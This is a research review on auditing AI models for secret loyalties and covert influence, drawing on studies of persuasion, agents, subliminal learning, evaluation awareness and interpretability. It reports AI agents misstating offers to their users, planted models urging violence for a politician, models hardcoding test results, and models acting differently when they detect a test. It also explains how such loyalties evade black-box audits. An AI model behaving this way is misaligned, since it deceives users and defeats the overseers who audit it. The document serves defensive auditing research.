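The 500 judges in the 2023 study reported what each post argued, not whether it changed their minds. The follow-up's preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that the slant appeared in writers' essays and later attitudes. Neither study measured how much the slanted text changed its readers' views.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured effects on readers, but with ordinary assistants that nobody had told to take a side. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote its own version from the writer's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writer could edit that version until it reflected their view. About 10,000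 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

Writers came across as more extreme (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (7.8) and far more informative (23.4) when they used AI. Readers also guessed that the writers were richer and better educated. In a later experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further than the same people's unaided writing. The gap was 2.9 points for the paragraphs in which AI had most changed how the writer came across, and close to zero where it had changed little. In another experiment, readers could entrust up to 20 pence to a paragraph's author, and they gave AI-assisted authors about 1.6 pence more.

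Röttger and colleagues think these distortions arise because developers train models to produce text that human raters like. As with flattery, most of these distortions are probably defects rather than covert influence, but they show that an assistant can sway people who never used it. The missing experiment would give writers a deliberately slanted assistant and then measure their readers' opinions. It would be fairly cheap to run, because many people can read the same paragraph and each can judge several.

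Writers can't be relied on to catch the problem themselves, since they edited the AI's paragraphs only 23% of the time and preferred them to their own in 63% of cases. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning them about it didn't reliably change either figure. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly help either. Generating several drafts and choosing the one that a trained model predicted would distort the stance least did help, cutting the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. However, the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version then fell from 59% to 49%, so a developer has a commercial reason to leave the distortion in.

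### Agents that bargain and buy

An AI agent is an assistant that takes actions for its user, such as negotiating a price. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude which belongings they wanted to sell and what they hoped to buy. Their agents then bargained with one another on Slack, and no human approved the deals. The researchers ran four copies of this market at once. The employees exchanged real goods, worth just over $4,000, in only one copy, where every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the others, the researchers secretly assigned each person either Opus or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

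For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12, but participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

Haiku negotiated less well but was not disloyal, so this was not covert influence. Still, an agent that quietly gave a favoured shop an extra $2 on each purchase would cost its user about as much, and the user would probably not notice that either. The design would suit an audit well because the people, goods and instructions stay the same while the agent changes. One of the agents could be the reference version.

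Agents also mislead people without any hidden instruction. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models, in which another model played the user. When this user took part, the agent's side earned 13.7% more on average, but the agent's rate of misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled. One agent threatened to turn to other buyers who didn't exist. Agents also misled or pressured their own users in 14.3% of negotiations, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real one was $48.

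This misconduct did not correlate with the payouts, so an auditor who looked only at final prices would miss it. An auditor who tested agents without a user present would also miss it. The misconduct also makes covert influence harder to find, because a false claim in a log may be a mistake that helps nobody. The auditor has to find out whether the false claims consistently favour someone.

Purchases are easier to test because a tester can repeat the same shopping trip many times. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) ran 1,000 trials for each type of product and shuffled the products' positions on the page to separate product preferences from position effects. An auditor could also switch which seller belongs to the assistant's maker, to check whether the assistant favors that seller. The affected third parties are sellers, who would lose orders without knowing why. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*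 (2026) tested whether agents fulfilled their duties to the users they bargained for, and found that completing a deal is a poor measure of loyalty.

Experiments on steering people towards sponsored goods have looked mainly at users. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants. A chatbot that actively persuaded people got many more of them to choose randomly sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. None of the experiments above had a person deal with an agent that secretly worked for someone else, so the size of the effect on that person is unknown.

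### Training one model on another's output

Developers often train one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher), a practice called distillation. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that the student can pick up traits unrelated to the content of that output. They called this subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls as well.

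Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They kept 10,000 outputs that contained only three-digit numbers and separators, so anyone inspecting the training data would have seen only numbers. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways. When the teacher favoured wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% under Qwen's usual system prompt.

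Cloud and colleagues explained this by the fact that teacher and student start from the same base model. A simplified version of their argument goes as follows. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change Δ to the shared starting weights, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's output on some input responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between that change and the teacher's is

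Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

So copying the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, tends to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction and never in the opposite direction. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights.

Later work found that a shared base is not strictly necessary, though transfer through numbers is usually far weaker without it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small student models on numbers and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. In the Pythia family of models, 97% did when teacher and student were the same model, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting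 weights and the order of training data were different, 19% did, and the median rise was 0.8 points.

Whether the teacher and student are the same model matters less when the student has access to the probability the teacher gives each possible next word, not just the words it produced. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) taught a teacher a numerical task, then trained a student on the teacher's filtered, unrelated output. The student learned part of the task from the probabilities (its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the answers, compared with 92% for the teacher's), but nothing from the sampled text alone.

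*Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes using normal-looking text to pass favourable attitudes towards Ronald Reagan, Stalin and Catholicism from one model family to another, though only under some conditions. Ordinary prose can carry hints that numbers can't, so some of the transfer may come from hints that the filtering missed. Passing on these attitudes is also closer to what someone planting a political slant would want than passing on a harmless liking for wolves.

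All of these results concern one model training on another's output, so they are not evidence that hidden signals in AI-written text affect human readers. The explanation above depends on adjusting a student model's weights to match a teacher model's outputs, and people don't learn that way. The readers in Röttger and colleagues' experiments responded to wording and arguments that anyone could see.

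### Is subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that the effect comes from a particular training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction,

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, whereas LoRA with rank r = 8 adjusts 64,000. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middling ranks, faded at very low and very high ones, and vanished under full fine-tuning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found it only with LoRA. They traced most of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity, which the student learns from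 the teacher. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student.

In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, Lawrence Feng (2026) reproduced the pattern, then eliminated it by tuning the learning rate (the size of each training step) and adding data. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. With a tuned rate, the trait transferred at low ranks from 10,000 examples. High ranks needed more data, and full fine-tuning caught up only as the data approached a million examples. Tang and colleagues have since found transfer under full fine-tuning in a much smaller model.

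Nief and colleagues therefore seem to be wrong that subliminal learning is a product of LoRA, but they were right that the effect is fragile. When they trained a student under Qwen's usual system prompt and tested it with no prompt, mentions of wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Even if they had been right about LoRA, that would not have reassured a certifier much, because many companies use LoRA to adapt a model for their own product.

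The effect is also easy to miss because it is fragile. Feng found that a student model could train for a thousand steps and almost never mention cats, while the probability it gave to "cat" rose steadily. An auditor should therefore measure those probabilities as well as read answers. Filtering is also unreliable. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering data by meaning may not control what a student inherits, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) cites evidence that a trait can survive rewriting of the data when the teacher and student are the same model.

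### What a certificate covering third parties must add

The certifier would have to sample text that users pass on to others. Volunteers could share their notes, the assistant's suggestions and the version they sent, and the certifier could add matched requests, such as a complaint about one airline and the same complaint about its rival. Readers who don't know the source would give their opinions before and after reading. The margin δ should depend on the size of the audience. A half-point shift in each of 10,000 readers is the same total shift as 50 points in each of 100 people, so a margin that seems harmless for a private chat may be too loose for a newspaper column or a memo to legislators. For agents, the certifier would sample complete negotiations and purchases, and repeat them with the suspected beneficiary swapped.

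Recipients also need disclosure, because telling the user doesn't inform the people who read the user's emails. The usual proposal, which the EU's AI Act adopts in part, is to label text as AI-generated. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in 2024. The messages moved support for a policy by almost 10 points on average, and labeling them changed this by only 0.1 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.7 to 2.0, so any effect of the label was probably small. However, the label described the author as an "expert AI model", and a less flattering one might work differently.

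A label saying only that AI wrote a text omits the most important fact, which is whose interest the text serves. A reader who learns that AI wrote a product review still doesn't know that the manufacturer paid for the assistant to praise the product. The disclosure would have to name that interest and stay attached to the text or, when an agent contacts a seller, appear in the agent's first message. This would make the influence open but might not weaken it.

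The certificate would also have to limit the reuse of the assistant's output for training. The developer could forbid other companies to train on it without permission, withhold the assistant's word probabilities from outsiders, and keep records of which models have learned from it. Before approving a reuse, an auditor could train one model on the assistant's output and a control model on a reference model's output, then compare the two. Tang and colleagues found that a trait that barely passes between copies of one model can still pass strongly to a different model, so the first model should start from the same base as the one the developer plans to train. These measures don't restrain anyone who has downloaded the assistant's weights and can generate as much output as they like. The certificate should therefore state that it doesn't extend to models trained on the assistant's output, and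 list any models whose output was used to train the assistant.

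## Testing a model's behaviour for hidden loyalties

The experiments described so far sample ordinary use. A secret loyalty may never appear in such a sample, because its principal may need the model's help in only a few conversations. Researchers use the term "activation condition" for the circumstance that triggers the loyalty.

An auditor with black-box access can send the model messages and read its answers, but can't inspect its weights. The auditor can try to get the model to disclose a hidden loyalty, or try to hold the kind of conversation that triggers it.

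### Ways of questioning a model

The simplest method is to ask the model whom it secretly serves, when and how. A model that hides a loyalty from users will probably deny it to an auditor too, so auditors also use prompts that make a denial less likely.

One technique is prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as a half-finished sentence admitting to a loyalty, and the model continues from there. Because a language model predicts what text comes next, it is unlikely to follow the start of a confession with a denial. In a variant, the opening words look like private notes in which the model plans its reply. The auditor can also remove the formatting that marks a conversation, so that the model continues a document about an assistant with a secret loyalty. Or the auditor can send one message and let the model write both sides of the rest of the conversation,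 in case it produces a revealing question that the auditor didn't think of.

Most of these tricks require control over the raw text the model receives, which ordinary chat products don't offer, so an outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation or a model with downloadable weights. Leading prompts can also produce invented answers. A model that has to finish the sentence "my loyalty is to" may supply a name whether or not it has a loyalty. A confession is therefore only a lead, and the auditor still has to check whether the model's behaviour matches it.

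Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, tests for the behaviour directly. The auditor describes in plain language what to look for. A language model then plays the user over many turns, adapting to the answers, and another model scores the transcript. The auditor can also repeat any of these tests with another politician as a matched control, because a model that helps supporters of both politicians do something dangerous is unsafe but not loyal to either.

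### Three models with a known loyalty

Testing how well these methods work requires a model whose loyalty is already known. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made such models from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model family, in sizes of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model behaved like a normal assistant until a user with extreme views wanted to do something drastic that would help one particular politician. It then encouraged the user, even towards violence. In new conversations that met this condition, the three models encouraged the user about 70% of the time. When the user favoured a different politician, the models did so at most once in 100 conversations.

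Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge. At each level they tried five static methods, whose prompts don't adapt to the model's answers: direct questions, the two kinds of prefilling, continuing a document, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. They ran each method's ten handwritten prompts three times, giving 30 answers per method and 150 per model at each level. The table shows how many of those 150 revealed the loyalty.

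| Level | What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the activation condition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | Both the principal and the activation condition | 7 | 20 | 25 |

None of the 1,350 answers at the first three levels revealed the loyalty. The result at level 3 is the most surprising, because there the auditor knew exactly when the behaviour appears. This may be partly because the activation condition included signs that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe. Asking a model about its secret loyalties is a clear sign of research, so the questions themselves may have prevented the behaviour.

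Naming the politician helped a little. The highest success rate at level 4 for any one method and model was 17%, when direct questions to the 7B model succeeded in 5 of 30 answers. In one successful attempt on the 32B model, the auditor named the politician in a single message and let the model write both sides of the conversation. Within a few turns, the model wrote a request for concrete plans and began to answer it.

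Detecting a hidden loyalty would be harder in a real audit than the table suggests. Lamerton and Roger counted a detection only after comparing the answer with the known loyalty. The AI judge they used for a first pass flagged 106 answers across all their audits, and only 71 of them passed this comparison. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no known loyalty to compare against, and so would have to investigate every flagged answer.

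### False alarms and matched controls

The Petri audits, with 20 conversations for each model at each level, also did not bring out the loyalty at the first three levels. At level 5, Lamerton and Roger had the auditing agent play ordinary, angry supporters of the politician who were ready to do something extreme. Reading the transcripts by hand, they found loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the 1.5B model, 50% with the 7B model and 40% with the 32B model. But they also found it in 70% of conversations with the untouched 1.5B model, which had no loyalty, so an auditor who compared only these rates would have flagged the wrong model. The untouched model presumably goes along with extreme requests on anyone's behalf.

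Matched controls help with this problem. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7B model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. With the static methods, 9 of 50 answers looked loyal to the real principal, compared with 2 to 4 of 50 for each of the others. With Petri, the real principal stood out on three of the four scoring scales. The Petri comparison at level 4 showed no meaningful gap, because the behaviour rarely appeared for any of the politicians.

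So a matched control can support a suspicion that is already quite specific, but it won't produce one. Even the gap between 9 and 4 answers out of 50 could easily be chance. Lamerton and Roger say that their samples were small and that the loyalty was unreliable outside its training setting. They report that the behaviour appeared less often under Petri than in their own test conversations, even when the auditing agent had every detail. Some detections may therefore have been missed because the loyalty was unreliable, not because the audit was weak.

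The auditors' task was also easier because a single transcript can expose a model that encourages violence on behalf of a politician. Finding a loyalty that made every answer slightly more favourable to one company would take large comparisons like those in the persuasion experiments, because no single transcript would reveal it.

### Screening the training data

A much simpler check worked better than any of the conversations. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, 100 random conversations from a training set and asked it to rate each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. They didn't mention a principal or an activation condition. When the examples that taught the loyalty made up 12.5% of the data, they accounted for 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating. They accounted for 3 of 5 at 6.25% and 1 of 3 at 3.125%.

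These figures measure how many alarms were correct, not how many examples the screen missed. A hundred conversations at 12.5% would contain about 12 of the harmful examples, so more than half of the harmful examples probably got a lower rating. These misses matter less because one conversation in which an assistant urges violence is enough to start an investigation. But the method works only if the developer hands over the data and the data looks bad. Lists of numbers that pass on a liking for wolves, for example, would get a rating of 1.

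### How large the search is

Knowing the principal made the difference between finding nothing and finding something, so an auditor who doesn't know it has to try candidates. Lamerton and Roger suggest sweeping through every pairing of a possible principal with a possible activation condition. With A principals, C conditions and k conversations for each pairing, the number of conversations is

N = A × C × k.

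Testing 200 principals under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search prohibitive even for a moderately broad list. If each conversation cost a dollar, this search would cost $200,000, which a large developer could afford fairly easily but a small independent auditor could not.

The bigger difficulty is that 50 conditions are probably far too few, because conditions combine. Ten yes-or-no features of a conversation, such as whether the user is angry, whether the topic is an election and whether the user works for the government, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The same search then takes about 4.1 million conversations. Searching any such list would still miss a loyalty that only a secret phrase triggers.

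The search also produces false alarms. In a sweep, all the other principals serve as matched controls, so the controls need no extra conversations, but there are 10,000 pairings to judge. If each has a 5% chance of looking suspicious by accident, about 500 pairings with no hidden loyalty will need a second look. Twenty conversations are too few to settle them. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 18% from 6%, roughly the gap in the static audit above, takes about 110 conversations in each group (for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level). Retesting 500 pairings would therefore add another 110,000 conversations.

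A threat model shortens the list by describing who might tamper with the assistant, what they would want from it and how they could get in. *AI Integrity* (2026) profiles four kinds of attacker (states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems) by motive, skill, resources and means of access. In its profiles, for example, states have very high skill and few budget limits, while terrorists would probably have to work through public datasets.

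An auditor of a bank's assistant might start by testing for loyalty to the bank, the firms whose funds it sells and the developer of the underlying model, using conversations where a customer is about to move money. Testing ten such principals under ten conditions would take only 2,000 conversations. An assistant in a foreign ministry would need a different list, with rival governments at the top. A certificate based on such a search should include the list, so that readers can see who is missing.

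Testing one representative of each group would save more work, but it could miss a loyalty to one particular person. If an auditor had tested one politician from each camp, Lamerton and Roger's three main models would have passed unless the auditor happened to pick the right person. The same test could have caught another of their models, which acted loyally towards other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, mostly ones who resembled its principal. Access to the weights may let auditors skip some of the search, as *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found in controlled settings.

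### Why a loyalty may be easier to find than other hidden aims

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* makes the optimists' main point, that a loyalty has to favour someone, so testers can list the candidates. The essay *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais* makes the case in most detail and counts about 25 high-priority principals: senior officials in adversarial and allied states, and the heads of AI companies. Adding every technical insider with access to training brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. Testing each principal under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations per condition, would take 25,000 conversations for 25 principals and 2 million for 2,000. Nobody can write a similar list of the goals that a model might have picked up by accident.

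Elon Musk would have been on the short list, so an auditor using it might well have caught Grok 4 looking up his opinions. But the list is meant to cover people who might use AI to seize power. Covert influence can also serve a drug company or a shop that wants more sales, and there are many thousands of those. The list also doesn't make the conditions any easier to count.

The essay also argues that models from different companies can check one another. If one company's model is secretly loyal to a certain official, another company's model probably isn't, because the official would have had to infiltrate both companies. A government that suspects one model could give the same work to Claude, Gemini and GPT and look for discrepancies. Models are more likely to share accidental goals than secret loyalties, since every company may fail to solve the same technical problem.

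The advantage of this approach over the sweep is that the auditor doesn't have to guess the principal first. The auditor can collect the disagreements and then ask who benefits from them. But models constantly disagree for innocent reasons, so the auditor would need many disagreements that favour the same party. According to the essay, the comparison fails if one actor gets into every leading company, or if one company gets so far ahead that it has no peer to compare it with. Its author thinks the second situation is more likely than not.

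The remaining arguments concern the attacker more than the model. Defenders can build models with hidden loyalties themselves and study how to detect them. Lamerton and Roger did this, but the results for black-box audits have been discouraging so far. An attacker who gets AI systems to do the technical work has to give them instructions in ordinary language, which may remain in the company's chat logs. An attacker who is caught once can also lose access permanently, although this is less effective against a state. Such deterrence may make loyalties rarer, but a person deciding whether to trust an assistant wants to know whether that particular model has one. It is also hard to trace a loyalty to its source, since a model can favour someone who played no part in creating the loyalty.

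The essay claims that loyalties are easier to deal with than accidental goals, not that they are easy. It also predicts that a capable model with a secret loyalty would do best to behave well for a long time and wait for a good opportunity. An auditor could then guess the right principal and topic and still see nothing unusual.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a serious problem for this kind of audit because a matched control doesn't protect against it. A model with a hidden loyalty could recognise the test and treat both politicians fairly, and the comparison would show no bias.

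Current models are good at recognising tests when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. All 12 models are older than the best models of late 2026. The benchmark assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. A model that can recognise a test when asked also may not consider whether it is being tested otherwise.

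Newer models often think about being evaluated without being prompted to. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage in six artificial environments. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, and in 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra rarely misbehaved, but Apollo concluded that this wasn't substantial evidence about the model either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being evaluated and testing lasted only three days. OpenAI suggests treating such results much like those of a test whose questions the model had seen in training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because of its evaluation awareness.

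Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a minimum, because Anthropic reports that its models don't always say when they recognise a test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators also examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for not reporting the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. Without that information, auditors can't correct the results and can only trust them less.

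The evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which this had at most a small effect on the answers of open models. The effect may depend partly on the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment and calls it very tentative. The experiment added one sentence to a task on which models tend to cheat, telling them that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

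Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their guess about what the test measured seemed to matter most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material.

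In a loyalty audit, though, the errors caused by test awareness are likely to be mostly missed loyalties, not false alarms. A planted loyalty is supposed to stay hidden, and its activation condition may explicitly exclude tests, as it did in Lamerton and Roger's models. Test awareness therefore doesn't explain away a result in which the model favours one politician over matched alternatives, but it may well be the reason a model favours nobody.

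Auditors can make tests look more like real use. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, and had the model redo that step with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these, far less than in Apollo's environments, though the rate in the original traffic was only 0.76%. An auditor looking for a loyalty could replay real conversations in the same way and swap the name of the suspected principal. But a rare activation condition may not have come up in real conversations. The auditor would then have to invent a scenario to test it, and the model is more likely to recognise an invented scenario as a test.

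## Evidence from inside the model and from its training data

White-box access lets an auditor run the model on hardware they control, record its internal activity as it answers, and test the effect of changing its weights. Some auditors also get the training data. This access could reduce the need for invented scenarios, because a loyalty might leave a trace inside the model even while the model behaves well. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep a secret and then looked inside them, on the premise that a model has to represent a secret somewhere to act on it. That seems right, but although the weights always contain the loyalty, the internal activity may show it only when something in the conversation triggers it.

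### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a language model represents every word the model reads as a list of thousands of numbers. A probe is a simple classifier that sorts these lists into two categories. To build one, a researcher can record the lists during some honest answers and some deceptive ones, average each set, and subtract the honest average from the deceptive one. The result is a direction w. The probe scores a new list a as w·a, and a high score means that the list resembles the deceptive examples.

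Probes have done very well at detecting planted deception. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reviews the results on a scale where 1 is perfect discrimination. One team's probes scored above 0.99 on models trained to misbehave after a trigger, and another's scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model. But the researchers knew what the deception looked like and could label examples of it. Haralambiev argues that these probes respond to a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it says, so they can miss a model without that conflict.

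A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. It rewrites the activity as a sum,

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where the d's are fixed directions, called features, and training forces almost all of the f's to be zero for any given word. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A feature might respond to legal language, say, or to criticism of governments.

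Suppose an assistant secretly favoured one drug company. A probe trained on examples of favouritism might score high when the company's interests were at stake and low when a rival's were. A sparse autoencoder might show a feature for protecting someone's reputation that was active in conversations about the company but not in otherwise identical conversations about the rival. Both tools therefore need matched controls as much as black-box tests do.

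### Finding a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues in March 2025, describes an early trial of white-box auditing in which the auditors didn't know what the model was hiding. The researchers built a model organism, a model deliberately given a hidden behaviour so that auditors can practise finding it. Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a second model that imitates human raters by scoring the assistant's answers. The model organism's hidden objective was to exploit 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate where it doesn't belong, and it had learned to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that teams in auditing games of this kind could fail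 even after tens of researcher-hours.

Nobody can repeat such a game with the same people once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI investigator instead of human teams, and 56 model organisms built from Llama 3.3 70B. The models have 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery, scepticism about AI regulation, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, two trained on documents describing it and two on demonstrations of it. One model in each pair had stricter training against confessing.

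The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The table shows success rates across all 56 models for the default investigator and some of the tools.

| Extra tool | Reads or alters internal activity | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 35.5% |
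| Petri conversations and summaries | No | 30.9% |
| Batches of plain text for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Batches of half-written answers for the model to finish | No | 51.6% |
| Pushing the activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools were the prompting tricks from the last section, with another model writing the prompts in bulk. The white-box tools helped mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter training, they lowered it by almost 4 points. On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stricter training, no tool added more than 2.1 points.

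A certifier can't take these figures as the audit sensitivity (the probability that an audit finds a hidden behaviour that is present) to expect in practice. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a clean model. The investigator also gets ten guesses per model, which is generous. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, which may make their models easier to audit than ones whose hidden behaviour arose more diffusely.

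### What a tool reveals and what an auditor concludes

Sparse autoencoders did help in particular cases. On one model, ordinary chat exposed the scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the scepticism in 8 of 16 runs. But two of the prompting tools exposed it in 15.

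None of the white-box tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. This is probably the closest published case to a model that favours an organisation only under a certain condition. The investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs by letting the model write the user's messages, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

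Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool turns up the right evidence but the investigator still reaches the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for flattery. Other tools, which pushed models towards honesty, often led them to confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on those.

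This gap may be partly due to using a small model as the investigator, and a better model might close it. But a human reading thousands of features would face the same difficulty, since it is much easier to check a suspicion against the evidence than to think of the right one. A certificate that mentions white-box tools should therefore report how often auditors using those tools reached the right answer on models with known behaviours.

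Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to avoid the need for interpretation by training models to describe themselves. They gave hundreds of copies of one base model different known behaviours, then trained a single small LoRA add-on that made each copy state its own behaviour when asked. When attached to a new copy, the add-on often produces a true description of a behaviour that was not in its training data. It scored 59% on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads internal activity. But Sheshadri and colleagues found and fixed a fault in the training data of some of their models, and the best prompting tool scores 58.0% in their corrected results, so the add-on's lead may be very small.

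The add-on also revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours of a replica of Marks and colleagues' model, compared with only 2 without it, but it never revealed the objective that connected them. An auditor of a bank's assistant could likewise end up with a list of odd recommendations and no proof of whose interest they served.

When the hidden behaviour was already in the base model before Shenoy and colleagues trained the add-on, the rate of correct descriptions fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. Methods that compare a fine-tuned model with its base, as *Diff Mining* does, have a similar limit. They suit an operator who has adapted someone else's model, because the difference isolates what the operator added. A loyalty that the original developer built in would be in both versions, so the comparison would not isolate it.

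### Knowing about someone and acting for them

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a loyal model must represent its principal distinctly from other actors and give the principal's interests special status. A distinct representation alone is not evidence of loyalty. Any model trained on the web has a detailed representation of Elon Musk, for example, and probably has features that respond to his name, whether or not it is loyal to him.

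A model's knowledge of brands can be a poor guide to its preferences among them. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and then to recommend one and pick a favourite. In 26 categories, the most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand. For running shoes, the models usually named Nike but picked Brooks. An auditor who assumed that the models favoured the company they represented most strongly would probably have suspected the wrong one.

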